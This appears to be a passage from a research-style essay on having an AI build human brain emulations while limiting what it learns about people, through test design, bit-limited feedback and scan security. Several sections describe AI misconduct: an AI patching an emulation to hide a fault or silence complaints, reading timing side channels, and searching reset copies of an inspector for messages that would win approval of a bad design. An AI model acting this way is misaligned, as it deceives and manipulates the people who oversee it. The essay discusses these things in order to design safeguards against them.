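The engineer would behave much the same in both cases, but a simple experiment on the simulation could distinguish them. Testers would make the dopamine cells fire. If the spikes stop at the damaged slice, the wiring is wrong. If they reach their targets but the receiving cells barely respond, the receptor number is probably wrong. Testers don't need to understand motivation to run this experiment, but they do need to know which of the brain's thousands of circuits to test, and that is difficult.

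Another participant in the dialogue says that when a simulation disagrees with the biology, he would usually look for errors in the simulator first, then in the scan, then in the biological recordings. If he found none, he would consider whether the project had failed to measure something important. He expects AI assistants to speed up all these checks and run many in parallel, but thinks working out what is missing will remain hard because it requires a deep understanding of the field.

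### Five ways to divide the work

A project could separate building the technology from checking it in at least five ways, and it could combine them. These methods differ in what they test and how much information about people they pass to the AI.

| Arrangement | What it can test | What the AI receives |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the method on animals, then apply it to people | Whether the method preserves abilities that people share with animals | Detailed results, but only about animals |
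| Show the AI only component and activity tests | Cells, synapses and patterns of firing | Recordings from a human brain, some of which encode thoughts |
| Have people who knew the original judge the emulation | Speech, memories and character | Whatever the engineers put in a repair request |
| Use a sealed evaluator, a program that keeps its questions secret | Answers and actions that a program can score | A pass or fail, or a rough score |
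| Use a separate AI that models people | Almost any behaviour, at high speed | Whatever the separate AI is able to send |

Engineers can give the AI the most feedback when it works on animal brains, and it could begin with simulated brain tissue. In the dialogue on davidad's plan, Anders Sandberg proposes a "neural pretty printer". Engineers start with an artificial network that performs a known computation and convert it into realistic model neurons. They fold those neurons into a three-dimensional shape like brain tissue, then simulate the images a microscope would take of it. The AI has to recover the original network from the images. Since the engineers know the right answer, they can report every error without revealing anything about people. But the simulated tissue contains only the mechanisms they thought to include, so the test would not reveal a kind of signalling that nobody knows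 about.

Testing on mouse emulations would catch some of these omissions. If the engineer's trouble comes from a bad rule for estimating receptors, mouse emulations made with the same rule might also be listless and fail to explore a new cage. The AI could then correct the rule on mice, with as much feedback as it needed, before anyone emulated a person. These tests should also reveal whether the simulator leaves out the changes in synapses behind learning. The dialogue mentions the danger that a human upload made with such a simulator would resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories.

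Tests on mice can't reveal a damaged slice in a particular person's brain, and a rule that works for mouse cells may need different numbers for human cells. Studying mice would also teach the AI something about people, since the two share much of the circuitry for fear and reward. For example, an AI that worked out how dopamine motivates a mouse would learn a little about what motivates its operators.

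If the AI sees only component and activity tests, it could find either fault without being told how the engineer behaves. The tests might show that cells in his frontal cortex fire 30 per cent less often than they did in life, and the AI could trace this to the missing axons or the receptors. It might instead hide the problem by making those cells easier to excite, which would correct their average firing rate but not their response to dopamine. If nobody recorded that part of his brain while he was alive, the emulation would pass the tests despite the fault.

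If the AI ran the whole emulation to collect these results, it would break the second condition of the working definition. The testers would therefore have to run the emulation on separate computers and send the AI only the comparison.

The engineer's family and colleagues are the most likely to notice that something is wrong. A participant in the dialogue points out that people understand roughly how minds work, or at least recognise the signs of serious trouble, and that human minds usually fail in human ways. This may be less true of emulations, because Linssen and Koene warn that shortcuts in building one could create mental disorders not found in nature. The engineer's wife can't tell whether he has lost axons or receptors, but a neurologist who hears her description might suspect the dopamine system, and a neuroscientist could then test it.

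The wording of the repair request now matters a great deal. If it reads "he answers questions but shows no initiative, and his wife finds this distressing", the AI learns which behaviour people notice and how they feel about it. It may also start adjusting the emulation until the complaints stop, which it could easily do by making him interrupt people. It would be better to ask the AI to retrace the axons that cross slices 40,000 to 40,100 and remeasure the receptors on a given type of cell. The AI would then have a target in the tissue that doesn't depend on anybody's approval. The engineers could also ask it to recheck nineteen other pathways that they have no reason to suspect, so that it couldn't tell which one had caused the complaint.

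A sealed evaluator returns even less information. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some safety methods built around human feedback might still work if developers replaced the people with a purely algorithmic, independent system. In the conversation Bensinger edited, Shah also mentions replacing the people with an automatic score. To test an emulation, psychologists could write questions, record the person's answers before the scan, and seal both in a program that runs the emulation and reports only whether it passed.

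The engineer might pass such a test despite his fault, because he does well whenever someone gives him a task, and almost every standard test gives him one. To catch the fault, the psychologists would need to include an hour without tasks and have the program count how often he starts something. If he then fails, the AI learns only that he failed. It doesn't know whether to look at speech, memory or dopamine, and the program can't diagnose the fault either.

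A separate AI that models people could notice his passivity, connect it with dopamine and write the repair request much faster than a neurologist could. Garrabrant described a slightly similar division of labour in the same conversation. He imagined a version of HCH, the tree of helpers that break problems into parts, in which well-intentioned aliens break up all the problems and consult humans only for social facts. He said he might be wrong about whether it would work.

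The project would now contain an AI that understands people and can experiment on a copied brain. All the reasons for avoiding human models apply to that AI, even though the one that builds scanners stays ignorant of people. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a project should decide early whether to model humans, and then do it either very well or not at all. A project with these two AIs would have to make one model humans very well and keep the other from modelling them at all. It would also have to limit communication between them, for example by letting the evaluating AI only choose one pathway from a fixed list. With 1,024 pathways on the list, each choice could carry up to 10 bits of information.

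### How many bits the AI receives

A pass or fail returns at most 1 bit, so 200 rounds return at most 200 bits, or 25 characters of plain text. A detailed error report with a million measurements at 8 bits each can return 8 million bits in one round. That is five times the size of the text in the experiment on relearning medicine, where a filtered language model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, or about 1.6 million bits at 16 bits per token. Much of the report would be measurements the AI could have predicted, and it is much harder to learn psychology from spikes than from prose. Still, limits on feedback have to start with detailed error reports.

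In many cases, the verdicts carry fewer than 200 bits. If the project stops as soon as an emulation passes, the AI can only see a run of failures that ends in a pass or continues to the last round. There are 201 such sequences, so the verdicts carry less than 8 bits in total. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same kind of counting for tests in which one of the two answers is rare. If at most ten of the 200 verdicts are passes, about 24 million billion sequences are possible, so the verdicts carry at most roughly 54 bits.

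An evaluator can give the AI some idea of its progress and still return fewer than 200 bits. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a method for machine learning competitions, in which teams submit answers again and again and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. Their method publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Over t rounds with a margin of η, on a scale from 0 to 1, all the replies together fit into

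(1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η) bits.

With a margin of 0.1, this is about 156 bits for 200 rounds and only 223 bits for 10,000, because a score can improve by 0.1 at most about ten times.

| Feedback after each round | Most that the AI can receive in 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | under 8 bits |
| Pass or fail, with no more than ten passes | about 54 bits |
| Ladder with a margin of 0.1 | about 156 bits |
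| Pass or fail, without restrictions | 200 bits |
| Score rounded to the nearest tenth | about 692 bits |
| A million measurements at 8 bits each | 1.6 billion bits |

An AI can learn a lot from a few pass-or-fail verdicts if it chooses what they test. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a million. An AI could submit two emulations that differ only in how confidently they speak, see which one passes, and learn something about the judges that a thousand verdicts on random emulations wouldn't have shown. Operators could make this harder by accepting a change to an emulation only if the AI can justify it with a measurement from the tissue.

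The AI could also learn from information that the operators didn't mean to send. If one verdict arrives after a minute and another after a week, the first emulation probably failed in some obvious way, so the evaluator should reply on a fixed schedule. All copies of the AI should also share one allowance. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when competitors hold several accounts, the test data needed to keep the Ladder accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a hundred copies of an AI each had their own allowance, the evaluator would need about a hundred times as much data, and no more can be collected from a person who has died.

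### What limited feedback guarantees

Statisticians have studied this kind of feedback because repeated testing misleads honest people too. They usually set aside some data, called a holdout set, and use it only to check a finished model. If they check repeatedly and adjust the model each time, it starts to fit chance patterns in that set, which is called overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated how easily this happens. They generated 10,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every example at random, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. An imaginary analyst picked the 500 attributes that seemed most closely related to the labels, after confirming each one on a holdout set of the same size. Because she then tested her model on the same holdout set, it appeared to be right more than 63 per cent of the time. On new data it was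 right about half the time.

They also proved a simple limit on the damage. Suppose that, whatever fixed message the builder receives, the chance of a bad outcome is at most β. If the evaluator can send N different messages, then the chance of a bad outcome when the message depends on the test data is at most

N × β.

With k bits, N is 2ᵏ. For an emulation, a bad outcome would be that an unfaithful copy passes the test. Suppose the test has 220 yes-or-no questions about the person's life, and an unfaithful copy has an even chance of getting each one right and must get them all right. Then β is 1 in 2²²⁰. After the AI has received 200 bits, the chance that an unfaithful copy passes is still at most about one in a million. If the project stops at the first pass, there are only 201 possible messages, and 28 questions give slightly better protection. A realistic test would forgive a few mistakes,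 so it would need more questions.

This guarantee holds however intelligent the AI is and however much computing power it has, which makes it unusually attractive for a project that can't predict what its AI will think of. But it depends on β, which depends on what the AI knew at the start. An AI that already understood people of the engineer's age and background could guess many of his answers, so its unfaithful copies would do much better than chance. The guarantee is therefore strongest for an AI that starts out ignorant of people. It also covers only what is on the test. An unfaithful copy that remembers everything, like the engineer without initiative, would pass a quiz on memory.

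Less careful restrictions offer much weaker protection. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, limited how often teams could submit and rounded the scores it published. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that defeats the rounding. The attacker submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that score better than half, and takes a majority vote among them on every question. By a rough calculation, 200 random submissions to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions would let the attacker get about 60 per cent of them right, and 2,000 submissions would raise that to about 79 per cent. The attacker would still get only half of any new questions right, having learnt nothing about the subject. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, the attack inflated scores on the standard leaderboard even when they were rounded to about 0.016. Their Ladder showed only a small error, because each published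 improvement makes it harder for the next random guess to beat the best score.

Dwork and colleagues also built a reusable holdout that gives fuller answers. The analyst first measures a model on her own data. The program compares her result with the model's result on the holdout set, and if the two roughly agree, it returns her own figure. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reduce the budget. Its main limitation, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), is that the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the size of the set.

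Emulations use up this budget when they pass on the AI's own data but fail on the sealed data, which could easily happen with the engineer if the AI had only recordings of vision and speech. An emulation that fails on both wouldn't use it up.

These methods were designed to let an analyst discover what is true in general without mistaking accidents for discoveries, not to keep her ignorant. In a second experiment, Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real connection to the labels, and their method still let the analyst build a good model. The reusable holdout relies on differential privacy, which makes each answer depend very little on any one item of data. Differential privacy would hide the engineer's answer to a particular question, but it could still reveal that people trust a confident speaker. For an emulation project, that general fact is more dangerous for the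 AI to know. Limits on feedback can therefore protect a test well but do much less to keep the AI ignorant, because what it learns depends on what the questions are about as well as on the number of bits.

### The cost of withholding feedback

Repairs take longer when the AI gets little feedback. Suppose the fault in the engineer's emulation could lie in any of 1,000 parameters, and each round of testing takes a week because people have to spend time with him. A neurologist's advice might narrow the possibilities to ten, which the AI could check in a few weeks. If the AI learned only whether each version passed or failed, and tried one parameter at a time, it would need about 500 rounds on average, or almost ten years.

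The delay would be much shorter if the AI could re-measure and replace parameters without harming the emulation when the old values were already right. It could replace half of the suspect parameters with new measurements and submit the result. If the engineer passed, the fault was in that half; otherwise, it was in the other. Halving the suspect parameters each time would find the fault in about ten rounds, and the AI would receive only about 10 bits. This is a strong reason to keep spare tissue and raw images, because fresh measurements let the AI make repairs without guessing. But the method assumes a single fault. If the emulation has several, correcting one of them won't make it pass, and a plain fail no longer shows which half to search. A Ladder score might still show this if the improvement is larger than the margin.

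Evidence from competitions suggests that a cautious evaluator can be almost as useful to honest participants as an ordinary one. Blum and Hardt recalculated the rankings for a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions, and their method changed only a few places in the top ten. However, the teams in that contest had a large set of labelled photographs to learn from and used the leaderboard mostly to check their work. An AI that isn't allowed any data on human behaviour would have no comparable data to learn from, so it would have to rely on the verdicts for guidance as well as for checking its work.

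Slower repair also means more failed emulations, each of which may be a person in distress, and gives competitors more time to build something dangerous. A participant in the dialogue on davidad's plan observes that the speed of such research depends on how often a team gets stuck asking what it has missed. If AI assistants speed up everything else, a team might face that question several times a day instead of a few times a week. A project that waits a week for each verdict loses most of that speedup.

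The best compromise is probably to give the AI all the feedback it can use on artificial networks, cells and mice, but very little on human behaviour. People would judge the emulated person, and a small group of neurologists and neuroscientists would turn their complaints into requests about tissue. The project should also keep one set of questions that it never uses to guide repairs. Kaggle does this by ranking teams at the end of a contest on data not used for the public leaderboard. As with brain recordings, each failed test would use up a set, so the psychologists would need to prepare several.

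The translators would be the bottleneck in this arrangement, since few people could turn a wife's unease into a list of axons, and even they would fail with some complaints. The engineers would then be tempted to send the AI the interview transcripts. A transcript of a one-hour conversation has about 9,000 words, or some 400,000 bits. That is as much as 2,000 times the limit for 200 verdicts, and nearly all of it is about how people talk to each other.

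## The finished emulation as a model of a human

If the engineers resist that temptation and the project succeeds, they will have a simulator and a scan of a person. Running the scan on the simulator produces the most detailed model of a human anyone has had. The AI may know no more psychology than it did before, but whether that remains true now depends on who can run the emulation and what they let the AI see.

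If the same AI writes the simulator and traces the person's brain scan, it will have had both parts of the emulation. The project could avoid this by having the AI develop its programs on animal data, then running them on the person's scan with computers that the AI can't reach.

### What the AI could do with an emulation

The table compares three situations, with a row for each of the six reasons for caution in *Thoughts on Human Models*. In the first, people run the emulation on separate computers and the AI never sees the output. In the second, the AI can run the emulation and talk to it, but the emulation remembers every conversation. In the third, the AI can also reset the emulation, try again, and choose its actions based on the emulation's responses.

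| Reason | No access | AI can run it and talk to it | AI can reset it and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less independent audits | Doesn't return | Returns in part, since the AI can ask what inspectors look for | Returns fully |
| Manipulation | Doesn't return | Returns in part | Returns fully |
| Badly encoded values | Doesn't return | Returns if the AI stores what it learns about people's wishes | Returns fully if the emulation's reactions define the AI's goal |
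| Threats | Returns for the people who care about the emulation | Also returns for the AI, if it cares about what the emulation wants | As for conversation |
| Mind crime | Depends on how people treat the emulation | Possible in every run | Possible in every run, with many more runs |
| Unexpected agents | Doesn't return | The AI hosts an agent, but a known one | The AI hosts an agent that may try to influence the search |

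Memory is the main difference between conversation and search. Someone who talks to a manipulator several times may become suspicious and warn a colleague. An emulation that the AI resets after each attempt doesn't remember the earlier ones, but the AI remembers them all.

An AI could use even an inaccurate emulation to find messages that would persuade the real person. Suppose one message in 1,000 would persuade an inspector to approve a bad design, and a poor emulation of her is persuaded by 90 per cent of the messages that would work on her and 1 per cent of those that wouldn't. If the AI tries 10,000 messages on the emulation, it is persuaded by nine of the ten that would work and about 100 others. A message picked at random from these has about an 8 per cent chance of persuading the real inspector, roughly 80 times the chance for one picked from all 10,000. The project therefore has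 to guard its failed emulations too, including those too damaged to do any research.

Scanning someone other than the inspector helps less than it might seem, because anyone worth emulating knows a lot about other people. The AI could ask the emulation of the retired engineer how his old colleagues reacted to bad news.

Threats become possible again even if the AI has no access to the emulation. A blackmailer who gets hold of a copy of the engineer can threaten to make it suffer unless the family or the project pays.

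### Guarding the scan

The stored scan is fairly easy to protect. The project can encrypt it with a random key as long as the file, then give the encrypted file to one organisation and the key to another, so that neither can learn anything about the person from its half.

To run the emulation, someone has to put the halves together. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a running emulation would fill 3 to 5 petabytes of memory, spread over 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip. Copying 4 petabytes through a 10-gigabit connection takes about 37 days, so guards would have time to notice a theft. The thief would also need thousands of chips to run the copy.

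The expense also makes secret searches harder. At the memo's central estimate of $40,000 an hour, 10,000 five-minute conversations would cost about $33 million in real time, or $7 million at five times that speed. An auditor monitoring the chips would almost certainly notice. But this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, because a stolen scan will still work in twenty years.

The project would have to guard its unfinished research too. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a complete human emulation would be very helpful, but that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be bad, because partial results would help people build more capable AI.

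### Mind crime

Bostrom's term covers cases in which an AI's own processing does moral harm, whatever the AI does to the outside world. Arbital gives the example of an AI that contains trillions of suffering conscious beings. They might be its models of people, the alien civilisations it imagines, conscious parts of its own machinery, or future versions of itself that it considers and then deletes. They could outnumber the people alive, because the AI could model many possible versions of each person.

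Nathan Rourke uses the term more broadly in his book *Mind Crime* (2025). His definition, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, covers the potential abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds. That includes harm that people knowingly do to an emulation on their own computers, so keeping the AI away from the emulation doesn't remove the problem.

It is unclear whether most models of people contain anyone who could be harmed. An efficient AI might predict a man's behaviour from probabilities over many possible men, without representing any of them in full. Arbital warns that even this might involve enough of the right computation to create a person. That person could be harmed even without being the same person as the man or having experiences like his.

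A faithful emulation leaves much less room for doubt, because the same internal causes operate in it as in the original brain. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. If so, an emulation that thinks, hopes and feels pain as the original did has the same claim to decent treatment, even though it runs on silicon.

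*J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, discusses a philosophy paper which objects that emulations might not feel anything. Nobody knows much about which things are conscious, and if two beings could behave identically while only one of them was conscious, no test of behaviour would show which one it was. But this uncertainty is a weak reason to treat emulations as if they could not suffer. If there is a one in ten chance that they can, running 10,000 of them in distress is as bad in expectation as causing the same distress to 1,000 people.

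### The ethics of test runs

These questions will come up long before anyone has a faithful human emulation, because the project will start with animals. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) says the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. He suggested more generally to the technology site Gizmodo that it might be best to assume any emulated system could have the same mental processes as its original.

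In *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), Sandberg applies this to laboratory work. An emulated mouse could be the ideal laboratory animal, but an experiment too painful for a living mouse may also be too painful for the emulation. This rule could greatly restrict an emulation project. The AI was supposed to get as much feedback as it needed from mice, but if each run counts as an animal experiment, a thousand resets of one emulated mouse count as a thousand experiments.

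Even Sandberg's rule may not be cautious enough for faulty emulations, because it uses the original as the guide to what the copy might feel. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the wrong rules for how synapses change could push an emulation into states impossible in a living brain, some of which might be worse than anything the original ever felt. Gizmodo's article includes a similar warning that the first conscious machines could resemble severely impaired infants, except that they would experience their own defects and have no representative on any ethics committee.

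Faulty human emulations will also come before faithful ones, and may greatly outnumber them. Some won't be able to speak, so the testers can't rely on them to complain. The testers might record only that the emulation failed to answer.

Ideally, the project would check whether a program is a person before running it. Arbital's behaviorist genie needs the same kind of test. Such a test might rule out personhood for a few hundred simulated neurons, but it is hard to see how it could ever do so for a whole human brain. Bogdan Butnaru points out in a comment on Arbital that a tester who runs a program and asks whether it feels conscious has already done the harm by the time he decides he doesn't know.

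The project can't leave this problem to the AI either. Arbital warns that an AI asked to think about consciousness is unusually likely to create conscious models in the process. An AI kept ignorant of psychology would also be ill-equipped to recognise suffering, so people would have to decide when to stop a test.

They could at least reduce the number of risky runs by testing cells and small circuits first, and by checking a few seconds of activity before letting an emulation run for an hour. They could also save an emulation when they stop it. Choi, in *Uploading the Mind*, reports Sandberg's view that an emulation restored from a backup has suffered only a partial death, because it loses only the memories formed since the backup. If he is right, pausing and saving an emulation would do it very little harm. But every saved emulation is another file to guard, and even a damaged one can help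 a manipulator.

### What consent can settle

Before the scan, a volunteer could agree to the death of his body, the use of his private memories and a programme of tests. That would answer the complaint that the project killed him or read his mind without permission. He could also set conditions, such as how much distress should end a test and what should happen to failed versions.

The volunteer's consent is less convincing for the failed versions of his emulation. An emulation that wakes up in pain may remember agreeing to the tests, but it can't withdraw unless someone gives it a way to. The volunteer also can't consent for other people. An AI that studied him could learn his wife's secrets, and it would learn things about human nature that it could use on anyone.

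A commenter on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* expected volunteers for uploading to be deeply atypical and possibly dangerous fanatics. Others mentioned astronauts, people already dying of cancer, and the 31 climbers who died on Nanga Parbat before someone reached the top. The first commenter replied that astronauts usually come home, whereas an upload is certain to die physically and will probably continue with a damaged mind in an impoverished world. The project would also have to choose from the few volunteers who were good enough at research. Recruiting terminally ill people seems the best answer to the worry about fanatics, though it would make the pool even smaller.

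*Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics. This seems right about consent in particular, since the person who set the conditions is dead and someone else has to enforce them.

### Why an emulated person might be a safer place for the knowledge

A defender of the proposal can admit that it ends with a human model, but argue that the emulated researchers now hold the knowledge of people and are the right ones to hold it. They have this knowledge because, like anyone else, they grew up among other people. They also have human goals, whereas an AI's makers may have got its goals wrong, and their colleagues have a lifetime's practice at noticing when someone is lying or unwell.

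A participant in the dialogue on davidad's plan adds that experimenters can check whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as in a biological brain. He also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake enough features of something is to be that thing. This makes a copied brain more reassuring than a network trained to imitate one.

The defence depends on limiting the AI's contact with the emulated researchers. If the AI can question them freely, it will learn about humans from them. The project could allow the researchers to give the AI only technical instructions, much like the repair requests used in testing.

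### Whether emulations would be trustworthy

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* doubts that emulated people would be any more trustworthy than AI. Drugs and minor genetic differences can noticeably change someone's thinking and personality, so small errors in an emulation might do the same and could produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in circumstances no human has lived through. The memo adds that researchers can see much more of what happens inside language models, and will have put far more work into aligning and testing them.

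That last comparison has less force against this proposal, which is meant for a project that doesn't yet have an AI it can trust with human affairs. If the project had one, it wouldn't need the emulations. The worry about small errors applies in either case, and slow changes in judgement would be the hardest to rule out with the tests described in earlier sections.

The original people may not be good enough either. One commenter on the dialogue thought a community of ordinary alignment researchers, given a hundred years, would choose a plausible but wrong solution and kill everyone. Another thought they could probably solve the problem if it is solvable. If the first commenter is right, faithful emulations would only make the same mistake sooner. Engineers might try to make the emulations smarter, but according to the memo, this would be a much bigger change than the biochemical ones that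 already alter personality, and its effects would be hard to interpret.

Davidad says in a comment on the dialogue that uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Another commenter imagines an upload of the physicist Edward Witten with this defect. It would know far more string theory than GPT-4, but couldn't build new ideas on top of one another and write groundbreaking papers. Such uploads might still be useful if people can break hard problems into pieces small enough to solve without new memories, which is also the hope behind HCH. Davidad was unsure whether they can, and doubted that uploading would save the world even if it worked, which is partly why he no longer pursues it.

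### Whether they would arrive in time

Schons thinks the first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, and that it could easily take decades longer. A commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer* sees only a small chance that digital people will come before advanced AI. The proposal avoids this objection because it starts with an advanced AI, but even a superintelligence would need time for the physical work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives these estimates for the stages, which mostly have to happen one after another:

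| Stage | Time with superintelligent help |
|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scan, emulate and check a mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months |

The whole process might take six months if almost everything worked the first time, but the memo's realistic estimate is more than a year. In the scenario that motivates the plan, a careless group builds its own dangerous AI only a few months after the careful group.

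The emulations would also be much slower than Arbital's example assumes. A detailed simulation has to update each neuron every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At five times normal speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each update. The calculations take about 11 of those, leaving about 9 for exchanging data. At ten times normal speed, the chips have only 10 microseconds, less than the calculations alone require. Arbital's researchers run 10,000 times faster than normal, which allows 10 nanoseconds per update, enough time for light to travel only three metres.

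Arbital's fifty researchers, running at five times normal speed, would need more than five years to do 27 years of work each, and the computing would cost about $95 billion. These figures assume current chips. A superhuman engineer could presumably design much better hardware, but building it would add to the delay.

The memo concludes that emulations are most likely to matter if governments agree to a global moratorium on further AI development and it lasts long enough. As a rough guess, its author puts a 10 per cent chance on emulations being useful in principle and, if they are, a 10 per cent chance on the politics allowing a moratorium, or 1 per cent for both. The plan is meant to end the race to build dangerous AI, but it may work only if somebody has already paused that race.

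### Who controls the copies

Someone who runs an emulated person could copy him without asking, delete him when he objects, or, if engineers understand the brain well enough, change what he wants. No employer or jailer has ever had that much power over anyone. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* argues that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever.

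Managers could make an emulated researcher's advice worthless just by resetting him. Suppose a careful researcher mistakenly approves a dangerous plan in 5 per cent of runs, depending on how the conversation goes. Managers who want his approval can restart him until he gives it, which will take 20 runs on average. They can then truthfully report that he studied the plan and approved it. The AI could carry out the same search on a copied inspector, but here people are doing it, so keeping the AI ignorant of psychology would not prevent it.

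An independent body could make this much harder by keeping a record of every run, including the 19 refusals. It would need to know whenever the managers started a copy. One way to ensure this is to give the body half of the scrambled scan, so that the managers have to ask for that half each time, and to run the copies on computers that erase the combined file afterwards.
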